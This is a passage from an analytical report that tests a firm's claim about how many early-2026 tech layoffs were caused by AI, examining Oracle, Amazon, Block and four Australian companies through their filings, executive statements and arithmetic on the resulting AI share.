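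Employees' accounts suggest that Oracle cut jobs in its health business. In March, The Next Web reported that employees posting online had described cuts of at least 30% in a unit called Revenue and Health Sciences. In June, the site attributed to TD Cowen an estimate of 8,000 to 10,000 job losses at Oracle Health. That figure is doubtful because it has the same digits as the bank's estimate of $8 billion to $10 billion in savings and may be a garbled version of it.

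The Cerner acquisition does not explain the timing of the cuts well. Oracle bought the company in 2022, and by May 2025 it had almost finished a restructuring, begun in fiscal 2024, that it attributed partly to its acquisitions. Surplus staff from Cerner may help explain which jobs Oracle cut in March 2026, but Oracle's need for cash is a better explanation of why it cut them then.

Funding is the explanation with the most support. Replacement and anticipation each probably account for some of the jobs. None of the evidence from the spring shows how many jobs each explanation accounts for.

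### What Oracle told the regulator

In its annual report, published on 22 June, Oracle said it employed about 141,000 people on 31 May 2026, down 13% from about 162,000 a year earlier. Its restructuring and related costs rose to $1.84 billion, from $374 million the year before. Of that $1.84 billion, $1.78 billion was for restructuring itself, mostly severance pay.

Oracle named AI as a cause in a section on risks to investors. It first listed other reasons for adjusting its workforce, including acquisitions, poor performance, and changes to its management, products and strategy. It then added that "the adoption and deployment of AI technologies across our operations have resulted" in workforce reductions and might do so again.

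That sentence is stronger evidence than a remark on an earnings call, because companies can face legal action over misleading statements in such filings. But it is narrower than RationalFX's label. It refers to AI in Oracle's own operations, which covers replacement and perhaps anticipation, but not layoffs made to fund data centres for OpenAI. Oracle also gave no number or share for the jobs it had cut because of AI.

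In the notes to its accounts, Oracle also wrote that the restructuring plan under which it cut the jobs was meant to carry out strategic measures and improve efficiency, "including through the adoption and integration of AI technologies across certain functions". Elsewhere it wrote that most of the plan's initiatives served "our continued emphasis in developing, marketing, selling and delivering our cloud-based offerings". Oracle had offset some of the savings by investing in other staff, other countries and its newer cloud infrastructure.

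The second passage is the closest Oracle came to confirming the funding explanation. Oracle moved money from some parts of the business to others, and it rents its cloud infrastructure to AI companies. But it also sells ordinary business software through the cloud, and has been moving customers there from older products for years. A salesperson who lost a job because customers had stopped buying software licences would fit this description even if AI played no part.

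The Next Web's headline on the filing put "explicitly blames AI" beside the figure of 21,000 jobs, which suggests that AI caused the whole reduction. In the Reuters article *Oracle workforce shrinks by about 21,000 employees amid AI adoption*, Singh (2026) described the restructuring as "partly driven" by AI and listed the other causes. Singh's description is the accurate one. The filing also contradicts the label "entirely AI-driven", unless RationalFX counts performance problems and changes of management as indirect effects of AI. However, the filing covers the whole year, so AI could have played a larger part in the 31 March layoffs than in Oracle's others.

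### A net fall of 21,000 against 25,254 layoffs

It is tempting to use the fall of 21,000 to check RationalFX's figure and conclude that the figure is about 4,000 too high. The two numbers measure different things. RationalFX counted people whose jobs Oracle cut, and did so for three months. The annual report gives the difference between two headcounts twelve months apart, after everyone who joined or left for any reason. The relation between them is

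layoffs in the year = 21,000 + people hired − people who left for other reasons.

Oracle must have laid off more than 21,000 people if it hired more people than resigned or retired, and fewer than 21,000 if it hired fewer. The annual report does not include the number of hires or the number of resignations and retirements.

The periods also differ. Oracle's fiscal year began in June 2025, seven months before the tally. Eurofound, an EU agency that records large restructurings, lists an Oracle programme of more than 3,000 cuts worldwide that was due to run from 3 November 2025 to 3 January 2026. Those cuts count towards the annual fall, but most are outside RationalFX's three months.

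Oracle had already recorded more than half the cost of its 2026 restructuring plan before the month of the big layoffs. Its *Form 10-Q* (2025) lists a restructuring expense of $402 million for June to August 2025. By the end of November, Oracle had recorded about $826 million under the plan, according to *Oracle is under pressure from more than $100 billion in debt* (Gerut, 2026). CRN reported another $156 million for December to February. The plan's total reached $1,804 million by the end of May, which leaves $822 million for March to May.

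These figures fit very different accounts of the 31 March layoffs. If RationalFX's 25,254 is right, Oracle laid off at least 28,000 people during the year, including the cuts in the Eurofound record. Its headcount fell by only 21,000, so it must have hired at least 7,000 more people than resigned or retired, or some of those it dismissed must still have counted as employees on 31 May. Either is possible, since Oracle wrote in its annual report that it hires in countries where skilled staff cost less, and the Eurofound record mentions long paid notice periods in Romania. Bloomberg reported a hiring freeze in the cloud unit, though, which makes large-scale hiring somewhat less likely.

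Suppose instead that hiring matched resignations and retirements, so that Oracle laid off 21,000 people over the year, and that each layoff cost about the same. March to May accounts for 46% of the cost, which would mean about 9,600 layoffs in those months, close to the lower figures in the press. Equal costs are a weak assumption, because severance is much cheaper in India than in California and a company may record the expense before people leave. Spread over 25,000 people, the $822 million comes to about $33,000 each, which is possible for such an international workforce. The annual report is therefore not enough to confirm or refute RationalFX's number.

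### How much the AI share depends on Oracle

Because RationalFX labelled every Oracle layoff as AI, a change in the estimate alters both the AI count and the tally by the same amount. With N standing for the layoffs it added for Oracle in April,

AI share = (12,638 + N) / (53,557 + N).

The 12,638 are the other AI layoffs, including Oracle's earlier 254, and the 53,557 are all the other layoffs in the tally. Putting 25,000 in place of N gives the published 47.9%. The table shows what happens with other estimates, and with other decisions about the label:

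| Treatment of Oracle | AI layoffs | All layoffs | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 added, all labelled AI | 42,638 | 83,557 | 51.0% |
| 25,000 added, all labelled AI (as published) | 37,638 | 78,557 | 47.9% |
| 20,000 added, all labelled AI | 32,638 | 73,557 | 44.4% |
| 12,000 added, all labelled AI | 24,638 | 65,557 | 37.6% |
| 25,000 added, a third of Oracle's total labelled AI | 20,802 | 78,557 | 26.5% |
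| Oracle removed altogether | 12,384 | 53,303 | 23.2% |
| 25,000 added, none of Oracle's total labelled AI | 12,384 | 78,557 | 15.8% |

If RationalFX had used the top of TD Cowen's range, the AI share would have been just over half, and headlines could have said "most tech layoffs." The bottom of the range would have put the share well under half, and Business Today's figure of 12,000 would have put it at little more than a third.

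The two lowest results come from removing Oracle altogether and from keeping its layoffs without the AI label. The first is the AI share among all the other companies. The second is the share RationalFX would have published if it had accepted the estimate of 25,000 layoffs but judged that they were not due to AI.

Whether Oracle's layoffs are labelled AI affects the AI share far more than how many layoffs there were. Adding or removing the label changes the share by 32 percentage points, while moving from the bottom to the top of TD Cowen's range changes it by 6.6. A rule that counts layoffs made to fund AI spending would justify labelling many of Oracle's, perhaps most, and would keep the share fairly close to the published one. The share would be much lower if the rule counted only jobs replaced by AI. Labelling a third of Oracle's layoffs, to match research and development's part in the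 fall in staff, gives 26.5%, and even that assumes AI coding tools had taken over the work of every job lost in that department.

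## Amazon: 16,000 cuts left out of the AI count

Amazon announced about 16,000 corporate job cuts on 28 January 2026, which made it the second-largest company in RationalFX's tally after Oracle. RationalFX did not say in its April release whether it counted them as AI layoffs, but its totals show that it cannot have counted them all. It attributed every Oracle layoff to AI, and

25,254 + 16,000 = 41,254,

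which is 3,616 more than the whole AI count of 37,638.

RationalFX could still have counted some of Amazon's cuts as AI layoffs, but at most 3,934, the number that its April release does not tie to named companies. The earlier editions suggest that it counted none. The March AI total that Newswav reported was too small to include them. In February, when the tally already included Amazon's cuts, RationalFX had found "at least 1,430 confirmed AI-related job cuts", according to a release on IT Edge News (2026).

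Readers of the April release could easily have assumed that the AI count included Amazon's 16,000 cuts. The headline on IT Edge News (2026) referred to "Oracle and Amazon's AI spending spree", and RationalFX's analyst, Cohen, cited the cuts in a comment about companies reassessing what human labour is worth compared with automated systems.

RationalFX did attribute Amazon's previous round of layoffs, three months earlier, to AI. Its report for the whole of 2025 put Amazon at the top of the list of AI layoffs, with the 14,000 cuts announced in October, according to Africa Eye Report.

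### What Amazon said about the October cuts

In June 2025, before either round of layoffs, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees in a memo that Amazon published that AI would mean fewer people in some jobs and more in others. He wrote that the net effect was hard to know, but he expected a smaller corporate workforce "in the next few years". He also described AI that Amazon was already using, including a rebuilt customer service chatbot, but did not connect it to any job cuts. A layoff based on his forecast would be made in anticipation of AI's effects, but he gave no number of cuts and named no teams.

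Beth Galetti, the senior vice president for personnel, announced the 14,000 cuts on 28 October in a message that Amazon (2025) posted on its website. She wrote that the company was reducing bureaucracy, removing layers of management and moving resources to its "biggest bets". She mentioned AI only later, to explain why a company that was doing well would cut jobs. She wrote that AI was letting companies innovate much faster, so Amazon needed to be "organized more leanly, with fewer layers and more ownership".

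Galetti therefore did give AI as a reason for the cuts, but an unusual one. She argued that Amazon had to make decisions faster because AI had sped up the world around it, and that having too many managers slowed it down. Her argument doesn't require AI to do the dismissed managers' work, so it is neither replacement nor anticipation. The "biggest bets" may include AI, which would make part of the round a case of funding, but she did not say what they were.

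RationalFX read the message as a plain admission, writing in a January release on IT Edge News (2026) that Amazon had told employees "the reason behind its latest workforce reduction was AI". Digital Journal's *After massive tech sector layoffs in 2025, what's in store for 2026?* (2026) repeated the claim. Computer Weekly's *Amazon links planned mass layoff to AI* (2025) had similarly reported that Galetti said Amazon's AI investments "prompted and enabled" the cuts. "Prompted" is a fair, if generous, reading of her argument about speed, but nothing in her message supports "enabled".

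Jassy rejected that reading on Amazon's earnings call on 30 October, two days after the announcement. He called the cuts "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", as Fortune (2025) reported. He attributed them to culture, saying that Amazon had grown quickly for several years and ended up with many more people and layers. In the longer answer quoted in CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*, he said that such growth can weaken the "ownership" of the people who do the actual work, meaning their authority to make quick decisions themselves. An Amazon spokesperson also told The Daily Beast that AI was not the reason for the vast majority of the cuts.

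RationalFX could have known all this when it published the 2025 edition in January, more than two months later. It cited the staff message as its evidence but did not mention that Jassy, the chief executive, had contradicted its reading. It could reasonably have decided not to believe him, since his "not right now at least" left open the possibility that AI might be the reason for later cuts.

### What Amazon said about the January cuts

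Galetti's January message did not mention AI (Amazon, 2026). She gave the same three aims as in October: fewer layers, more ownership and less bureaucracy. The closest she came to the earlier passage was saying that the world was "changing faster than ever".

She also wrote that many teams had finished reorganising in October, but that others "did not complete that work until now". DW accordingly described the January cuts as completing a single move to eliminate around 30,000 corporate jobs. Amazon's accounts weakly support this. MarketBeat (2026) reported that the company charged $730 million of severance to the last quarter of 2025, which ended four weeks before the January announcement. If that money was for the January round, Amazon had already planned the round by then, but some or all of the money may have been for people dismissed earlier.

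Amazon also repeated its denial, telling the Daily Herald by email that AI was "not the reason behind the vast majority of these reductions", nearly the same wording the spokesperson used in October. Particle News' *Amazon’s 16,000 Corporate Layoffs Put AI Rationale Under Scrutiny* links that statement to the January round.

Journalists disagreed about how to describe the January cuts, just as they had in October. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentioned both Amazon's plans to replace corporate workers with generative AI and its heavy hiring during the pandemic. Fortune (2026) said the cuts were probably meant to trim corporate bloat, though it gave the October figure of 14,000 for them. Helhoski and VanderKnyff (2026), in *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs*, listed Amazon among the companies that had "explicitly pointed to" investment in AI as the driving force,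 although Galetti had not done so in January.

### Whether the two rounds deserved different labels

Galetti included a passage about AI in Amazon's October statement and left it out in January, the only difference between the statements that could justify labeling the two rounds differently. A compiler who relied only on the dismissal message, and counted any mention of AI as a reason, would apply the AI label only to the first round. RationalFX may have done roughly this. In February, according to African Eye Report, it recorded that Amazon's management had cited efforts to streamline reporting, speed up decisions and boost efficiency, and it did not apply the AI label.

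Anyone can check that rule, and it stops the compiler from guessing at motives. But it counts a manager dismissed in October as an AI layoff and excludes a colleague whose team took until January to draw up its plans, even though the January cuts completed the same reorganisation for the same stated reasons.

Oracle is a bigger problem for the rule. Its dismissal emails did not mention AI either, so a rule based on such messages would have excluded its cuts too. RationalFX must have also considered the money Oracle was moving into AI infrastructure.

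Amazon expected to invest about $200 billion in 2026, and Amazon (2026) listed AI first among the opportunities behind that figure, ahead of chips, robotics and satellites. Verdict (2025) had already argued that AI was the reason for Amazon's layoffs, "but not in the way many have assumed". It said Amazon's profits fell far short of what its data centres required, so the company had to keep borrowing, and it cut staff to keep its finances healthy enough to borrow. Amazon's cash figures partly fit this argument. Its free cash flow, the money left after it has paid for equipment and buildings, fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025.

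But Amazon still had cash left over, whereas Oracle had a large shortfall. Layoffs could also pay for much less of Amazon's plans. Even at $400,000 per job, the highest saving implied by TD Cowen's estimate for Oracle, 16,000 cuts would save Amazon $6.4 billion, or about 3% of its planned investment. The bank's estimate of Oracle's savings is 14% to 18% of what Oracle spent on equipment and buildings that year. Funding therefore explains Amazon's cuts less well than Oracle's, so RationalFX had a reason to treat the two companies differently, though it did not state one.

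The best defence of leaving out the January cuts is that Amazon's official statements denied they were connected to AI, and the company had little to gain from denying it. The TradingPlatforms analyst Savisheva suggested that investors reward companies for presenting layoffs as a move towards AI. If so, Amazon passed up that reward. Plumb, whom Amazon laid off after eight years, told the Daily Herald that a bloated company can cut staff, attribute it to AI "and now you've got a value story". RationalFX also gave up a more striking headline by leaving the cuts out, and it kept to that decision in February, March and April.

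Amazon had other reasons to play down AI. It is asking employees to use AI tools every day, and they may be less willing if they think they will lose their jobs to the tools. Jassy had also already alarmed many people with his June forecast. His denial is evidence about what caused the cuts, but it is not conclusive. RationalFX also claimed to count layoffs attributed "directly or indirectly" to AI, and Galetti's October argument about speed is about as clear an example of an indirect cause as a company is likely to provide. If the October cuts belong in the count because of that argument, the January cuts do too, because they completed the same work.

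On balance, RationalFX's decision on the January cuts is easier to defend than its decision on the October ones. Amazon said both times that AI was not the main reason, and neither RationalFX nor the journalists who disagreed produced an internal document or a list of automated tasks to show otherwise. RationalFX should probably have left both rounds out of its AI count, or put both in a separate category for layoffs that AI may have contributed to.

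### TradingPlatforms changed its label too

Like RationalFX, TradingPlatforms left Amazon off its AI list in April, describing the cuts as part of a push to simplify the organisation, according to Oman Observer. By July it had relabelled nearly all of them as AI-related, listing 17,094 such layoffs at Amazon.

The only reason the Oman Observer article on the July edition gives is that Jassy had warned generative AI would shrink the corporate workforce. He made that forecast in June 2025, ten months before TradingPlatforms decided not to apply the label. Compare the Cloud's report on the first-half figures noted that Amazon presented the January cuts as removing management layers, not as a response to AI.

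A forecast is also a poor basis for labelling particular layoffs. Jassy expected AI to reduce the workforce over several years. If that forecast made the January cuts AI layoffs, then any corporate job Amazon cuts until about the end of the decade would count as one too, including jobs in a business it closes because customers lost interest.

### The effect on the AI share

If RationalFX had labelled Amazon's 16,000 cuts AI as well, the AI share would have been 68.3%, and the headlines would have said that AI caused two thirds of tech layoffs. Together with the decision about Oracle, there are four possible results:

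| Companies whose layoffs count as AI | AI layoffs | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle and Amazon | 53,638 | 68.3% |
| Oracle only (as published) | 37,638 | 47.9% |
| Amazon only | 28,384 | 36.1% |
| Neither | 12,384 | 15.8% |

Only two companies' labels change from row to row, and those two yes-or-no decisions can move the share by more than 50 percentage points. Excluding both companies entirely leaves 37,303 cuts, of which 12,384 (33.2%) are attributed to AI.

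Amazon's label also affects the comparison with 2025:

| Treatment of Amazon's two rounds | AI share, 2025 | AI share, early 2026 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| October AI, January not (as published) | 28.5% | 47.9% | 19.4 |
| Both AI | 28.5% | 68.3% | 39.8 |
| Neither AI | 22.8% | 47.9% | 25.1 |

Either consistent treatment shows AI layoffs rising more steeply than the published figures do. That is hard to reconcile with RationalFX choosing its labels to make the trend look dramatic. More likely, it was careless or applied a rule to one message at a time.

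Part of the problem is that RationalFX gives each announcement a single cause. Amazon denied that AI was behind "the vast majority" of its cuts, which implies that AI may have been behind some. RationalFX counted none of them as AI-related, yet it counted all of Oracle's cuts, which came from a restructuring only partly related to AI. If AI accounted for a tenth of Amazon's cuts, the AI count would rise by 1,600 and the share would reach 49.9%, 41 jobs short of a majority.

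Even an assessment of each job would leave some cases unresolved. Suppose Amazon added a layer of managers in 2021, when it was hiring quickly, and dismissed one of those managers in January 2026. Jassy wanted faster decisions, partly because AI had made competitors faster, and the manager's salary could now be spent on data centres. Pandemic hiring, company culture and AI all contributed to the dismissal, and Amazon itself might not know whether it would have happened without AI.

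## Block: 4,000 cuts the chief executive attributed to AI

On 26 February 2026, Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, announced that it would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Block owns the shop payment service Square and the money app Cash App. Unlike Amazon, which denied that AI was the main reason for its layoffs, Dorsey said AI was the reason for Block's. This is the largest cut in the tally that a company's leader openly tied to AI. RationalFX's decision to label all 4,000 layoffs as AI-related is easy to defend if the company's own explanation is the deciding criterion.

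### What Dorsey claimed

In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, Dorsey wrote that "intelligence tools", his term for AI, had changed what it means to build and run a company. He said a much smaller team using Block's tools "can do more and do it better", and that the company was "already seeing it internally". He said the tools were improving faster every week and predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year. He wanted to make those changes on his own terms rather than "be forced into it reactively".

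In his note to staff, which he posted on X and Fortune (2026) quoted, the chief executive credited the new way of working to AI tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams". He was giving a second reason besides AI, because a company can remove layers of management without it.

Payments Dive reported that Block would lean on AI "to replace the eliminated workers". Dorsey made a slightly different claim, that people get more done with AI, so the company needs fewer of them. The cuts still count as replacement if the tools were already doing enough of the work when Block made them, but they were anticipatory if Block was relying on the tools to improve.

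Block published one number that helps to decide. In the prepared remarks for Block's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Call*, its finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, said that each engineer was shipping over 40% more code than in September. Suppose everyone at Block had become 40% more productive. The staff needed for the same output would be

10,000 / 1.4 ≈ 7,100.

That would justify about 2,900 of the 4,000 cuts. To do the same work with 6,000 people, Block needed a productivity gain of about 67%. The other 1,100 cuts, approximately, must have been based on expected gains, on work that Block planned to stop doing, or on something unrelated to AI. The real gap was probably larger, because many of Block's employees were not engineers and Ahuja gave no figure for them. She also said that some of the automation was nearly fully rolled out and some was at an earlier stage.

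Dorsey also appears to have chosen the size of the cut in anticipation of what AI could do. Burleigh (2026) reported in *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* that Dorsey tried new AI models in December and then worked out the minimum staff Block needed to keep its services running, comply with regulations and grow. That is a different calculation from adding up the jobs AI had already taken over. Block had been building AI tools for two years, but the roughly two months between those trials and the announcement were too short to automate 4,000 jobs.

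Block's leaders therefore had some evidence that AI was replacing engineers, but most of the cut was probably a bet that the tools would do more. This fits Ahuja's account in Fortune (2026) that new tools, including Block's in-house AI agent, goose, had given leaders confidence that smaller teams could handle "really meaningful bodies of work".

### Whether Block was undoing pandemic hiring

Critics of AI explanations often point to overhiring, and Block had hired very quickly. It gave the year-end figures up to 2024 in its annual reports:

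| Date | Employees (approximate) |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 3,800 |
| End of 2020 | 5,500 |
| End of 2021 | 8,500 |
| End of 2022 | 12,400 |
| End of 2023 | 13,000 |
| End of 2024 | 11,400 |
| Late November 2025 | under 11,000 |
| February 2026, before the cut | just over 10,000 |
| After the cut | just under 6,000 |

Block more than tripled its staff in four years, partly by buying companies such as the lender Afterpay in 2022. The February cut returned its headcount to between its 2020 and 2021 levels. By then, Block had reversed about three quarters of its growth since 2019.

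Dorsey had admitted in a late-2023 note to staff, quoted by Fortune (2024), that the company's growth had "far outpaced" that of its business and revenue. He capped the workforce at 12,000, and Block laid off about 1,000 people in early 2024, according to Hays (2024). He also reorganised the company by type of work, so that engineers for Square and Cash App no longer belonged to separate businesses.

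By February 2026, though, the business had largely caught up with its headcount. Block's gross profit (revenue minus direct costs) rose from about $1.9 billion in 2019, or roughly $500,000 per employee, to $10.36 billion in 2025, or about $1 million per employee. Inflation explains only a small part of that increase. A company can still have too many managers while it earns more per employee, but Block was no longer overstaffed in the sense Dorsey meant in 2023. Overhiring can explain why Block had people to spare, but it does not explain well why Dorsey decided that 6,000 was enough when he had set the cap at 12,000 two years earlier.

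Some of the people Block cut would probably have gone anyway. Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported in *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push*, nearly three weeks before the announcement, that up to a tenth of the staff, or about 1,000 people, were at risk in performance reviews. Some may have left before Dorsey counted his staff at "over 10,000", and others may be among the 4,000.

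### Which jobs went

Block did not break down the 4,000 cuts by team in its shareholder letter, and Kurtenbach (2026) reported for the Associated Press the next morning that it was unclear how they would be spread across the company. This matters because Ahuja's evidence covered only engineers, so her figure would deserve much more weight if Block had mostly dismissed engineers than if it had mostly dismissed marketing staff.

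One dismissed employee had joined Block only weeks earlier to build AI, according to Fortune (2026). It would be odd for a company fully committed to AI to cut that job, and AI is unlikely to have taken it over in a few weeks, but one case is not enough to judge the rest of the 4,000 cuts.

Block's *Q1 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that the company also expanded its field sales team in the United States and abroad. This team visits restaurants and shops to sign them up for Square, and Block said it was adding people because earlier hiring had brought good returns. That is consistent with Block having judged which roles were still worth paying people to do. A company that only wanted lower costs might have cut the sales team as well.

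### What happened after the cut

The strongest evidence for Dorsey's claim came two months later, when Block reported in the same letter that by mid-April each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to its live software as in January.

Overhiring alone could not produce that increase. Suppose Block dismissed 40% of its engineers and none of them had been writing code. Spreading the same number of changes over the remaining 60% would give 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67 times as many per engineer. The reported increase is well above that, so the remaining engineers must have been making more changes than before, and AI tools are the obvious reason. Block reported that one such tool, Builderbot, was making 15% of the changes, with a person only approving the result.

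A count of changes is still a poor measure of useful work, because AI may split a job into more, smaller changes. Block's figures suggest that faster work did not make its software less reliable, since the rate of incidents after a change was over 70% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier. Most of that quarter came before the layoffs took effect, but the company wrote that the rate had kept improving since. All these figures come from Block and cover only engineering, but within that limit the bet seems to have succeeded quickly.

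The financial results are harder to interpret. Block made an operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter, after $852 million in charges for the restructuring, legal claims and other items. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) reports that adjusted operating income, which excludes such charges, rose to $923 million in the third quarter from $480 million a year earlier. Gross profit rose 22%.

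商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese business report, took the results as a sign that AI was replacing the dismissed staff, noting that spending on product development had fallen 11%, to $636 million, while gross profit grew. But 11% is a small drop for a company that had cut over 40% of its staff. Block may have kept a larger share of its developers than of its other employees, or spent much of the savings on other things, such as AI tools.

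24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) instead credited the rise in profit almost entirely to Cash App's lending. Lending did grow fast, and was already doing so before the layoffs, but it also brought losses. Block's losses on transactions and loans rose by about $240 million from a year earlier, offsetting a good part of the $580 million increase in gross profit.

The job cuts must have contributed too. Block expected the restructuring to save $800 million to $900 million a year, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. That is $200 million to $225 million a quarter, or about half of the $443 million rise in adjusted operating income. The annual savings come to about $200,000 to $225,000 per job cut, far below what TD Cowen's estimate implied for Oracle.

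Block would keep growing and save on salaries if AI had taken over the work of the staff it cut, but also if those staff had been surplus since 2022. Its lower costs therefore do not show which explanation is right. The engineering figures are better evidence because they would differ between the two.

In August, Dorsey said Block was developing and shipping products faster despite the cuts, and that other businesses could copy the strategy, according to Adams (2026) in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*.

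Dorsey had also defended making one very large cut, telling staff in a February note quoted by NewsX that "repeated rounds of cuts are destructive to morale." On 4 November, the day after its third-quarter results, Block began another round. Baller Alert, an entertainment site relaying a Business Insider report, said the cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations. The number of jobs was not public. The new round may mean that the tools had improved enough to take on more work, or that Dorsey's February estimate of the minimum staff was wrong.

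### What the stated reason is worth

Dorsey's statements prove that Block gave AI as its reason for the cuts. They are also fairly good evidence that he believed it, since he had not blamed AI every time he cut jobs. Benzinga reported that when Block laid off 931 people in March 2025, he told staff the aim was not "replacing folks with AI". He attributed 391 of those cuts to strategy, 460 to performance and 80 to removing managers. But AI may simply have become a more appealing explanation to give by 2026.

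The statements leave open how many of the jobs would have gone without AI. The number of cuts that AI caused is

4,000 − the cuts Block would have made anyway.

Nobody can observe how many jobs Block would have cut without AI, but its earlier layoffs give a rough idea. The company cut about 1,000 people in early 2024 and 931 in March 2025, and about as many were at risk of losing their jobs in the February 2026 performance reviews. If 1,000 of the 4,000 would have lost their jobs in an ordinary year, AI caused at most 3,000 of the cuts. Counting only those would lower RationalFX's AI share from 47.9% to 46.6%, and counting none of Block's cuts would lower it to 42.8%. Block matters more when Oracle is excluded, because it then accounts for almost a third of the AI layoffs.

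Dorsey also blamed a chain of command that slowed down information and said he wanted a model with fewer managers, according to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026). That explanation hardly depends on AI. Amazon gave much the same reason for its January cuts, which RationalFX left out of its AI count. The AI and management explanations can both be true of Block, because AI can pass on information that managers used to carry. But Dorsey had been removing managers since at least March 2025, when by his own account AI was not the reason.

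### Reasons to name AI and reasons to keep quiet

Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened on the morning after the announcement, according to Kurtenbach. The stock had lagged while the company restructured, as Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) noted. Block also published strong results on the day of the announcement and forecast that adjusted operating income would grow 54% in 2026. Payment Expert's *AI made us do it* (2026) linked the rise to both the cut and the higher forecast. A cost-cutting programme of the same size that was not attributed to AI might have lifted the shares nearly as much.

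AI is also a more flattering explanation than overhiring. Dorsey led Block when it tripled its staff, so he would be to blame for overhiring, whereas cutting jobs because of AI makes him look like a leader who saw the future early. His later claims about the layoffs also advertise a product. Block now uses a platform called Builderlab to sell the AI tools it developed for its own staff, and customers are more likely to buy them if they believe the tools let Block run with 40% fewer people. Block did not have this revenue in February, and its operating chief, Owen Jennings, expected the first revenue directly from AI tools in the last quarter of 2026.

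Legal risk gives companies a reason to be vague. Block's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), its formal notice of the cuts to the US securities regulator, said only that the company wanted a structure that fitted its "operating model and strategic priorities". It mentioned AI among the risks, warning that the "expected benefits" of the tools might not appear. Dorsey's letter was attached, but Block stated that it was "furnished" and not "filed", which exempts it from one of the stricter liability rules for such documents. Block therefore made its boldest claim about AI where its legal risk was lower, although general rules against misleading investors still applied.

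Naming AI can also make the remaining staff reluctant to use the tools, a risk Amazon faced too, and it commits the company to a claim that later layoffs or rehiring could undermine. According to Baller Alert, Block's November notice to employees did not mention AI specifically, but referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks" and to moving people to more complex work. That describes replacement more directly than anything in Dorsey's February letter. Counting only layoffs where the company mentions "AI" would include the February cuts but miss the November ones.

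## WiseTech, Atlassian, Telstra and Envato: every Australian cut labelled AI

RationalFX recorded 4,450 layoffs at four Australian companies: WiseTech Global (2,000), Atlassian (1,600), Telstra (650) and Envato (200). Its April release, published by ITEdgeNews, tied "every single one" of them to AI and automation, a pattern RationalFX found in no other country. These cuts make up 12% of the layoffs RationalFX attributed to AI, or 36% if Oracle is excluded. The companies themselves gave much more varied explanations.

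The pattern also depends on which companies RationalFX included. In late February Telstra's rival Optus said it expected to cut 200 to 300 jobs, and the Commonwealth Bank cut about 300, mostly in technology. The bank said AI "is not the driver of these role changes", according to *WiseTech axes 2,000 jobs, CBA cuts hundreds as AI ramps* in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. RationalFX may not regard a bank as a technology company, but it had no obvious reason to count Telstra and leave out Optus. Australia's 100% AI share rests on how RationalFX labelled only four companies, and adding Optus without an AI label would have lowered it to about 95%.

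### WiseTech: a plan that runs into 2027

WiseTech, a Sydney company that makes software for freight and customs, announced its cuts on 25 February. WiseTech Global's statement to the stock exchange, *WTC reaffirms FY26 guidance & accelerates AI transformation* (2026), forecast the loss of "approximately 2,000 roles in FY26 and into FY27". The company's financial year ends on 30 June, so the cuts could continue until mid-2027. Reuters' *WiseTech to axe a third of global workforce in two‑year AI pivot* (2026) reported that they would affect about 29% of some 7,000 staff in 40 countries.

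WiseTech gave AI as the main reason for its cuts. It planned to shrink its product development and customer service teams by up to half, and its chief executive, Zubin Appoo, said the era of writing code by hand was over. He told Reuters reporters Manekar and Thomas that some projects that once took six or seven months now took a day. If such examples are common, AI was already doing part of the developers' work. Appoo gave no similar example for customer service, and said staff who dealt directly with customers would still need plenty of personal contact with them.

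The size of the cut seems to reflect what WiseTech expected AI to do more than what AI was already doing. The company set its ceiling of 50% in February and was still redesigning its teams in May. *'People are terrified'*, a release from the technology workers' union Professionals Australia, described internal messages suggesting that AI could automate white-collar jobs within 18 months.

WiseTech also had a reason to cut jobs that had little to do with AI. In August 2025 it bought e2open, an American supply-chain software company, for $2.1 billion, mostly with borrowed money. WiseTech had about 3,600 employees according to its last annual report before the cuts, so e2open probably accounts for most of the growth to 7,000. Merged software companies usually have some people doing the same work. By the end of June, WiseTech had found savings of $64 million a year at e2open, $34 million from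 the AI programme and $17 million from an earlier efficiency drive, according to WiseTech Global's *WTC record revenue, up 79%, exceeds guidance EBITDA, up 54%* (2026). This separate reporting gives the AI label some support, but the AI programme also covered e2open's staff, and WiseTech itself decided how to categorise the savings.

WiseTech did not mention AI to all its staff. Staff outside China received an email headed "Our AI Transformation – next steps", while staff in China received one about a "global transformation" that didn't mention AI, according to Information Age's *WiseTech's damaging AI layoffs hit by scandal*. Chinese labour law makes it risky for companies to cite AI as the reason for redundancies, and Appoo reportedly told staff that countries had different legal requirements. Anyone compiling layoff data from these emails would have attributed the cuts to AI outside China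 but not within it, though they were part of the same programme.

### Counting the whole plan in one quarter

RationalFX counted all 2,000 WiseTech cuts in the quarter when the company announced them. Layoff trackers generally count this way, which is fast. But RationalFX wrote that 78,557 technology workers "have lost their jobs", which was not yet true of most of WiseTech's 2,000. In May, weeks after the tally closed, WiseTech told the first of its Australian employees that they were redundant. By 30 June it had cut about 1,200 roles worldwide, or 60% of the plan, leaving about 800 for the following year.

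The mistake grows when RationalFX projects the quarter over a whole year. Its formula turns WiseTech's contribution into

2,000 × 365 / 90 ≈ 8,100 layoffs,

which is more people than the company employed. Counting the whole plan at once has little effect on the AI share, because WiseTech's cuts are in both the AI count and the tally. Removing all 2,000 from both lowers the share from 47.9% to 46.6%.

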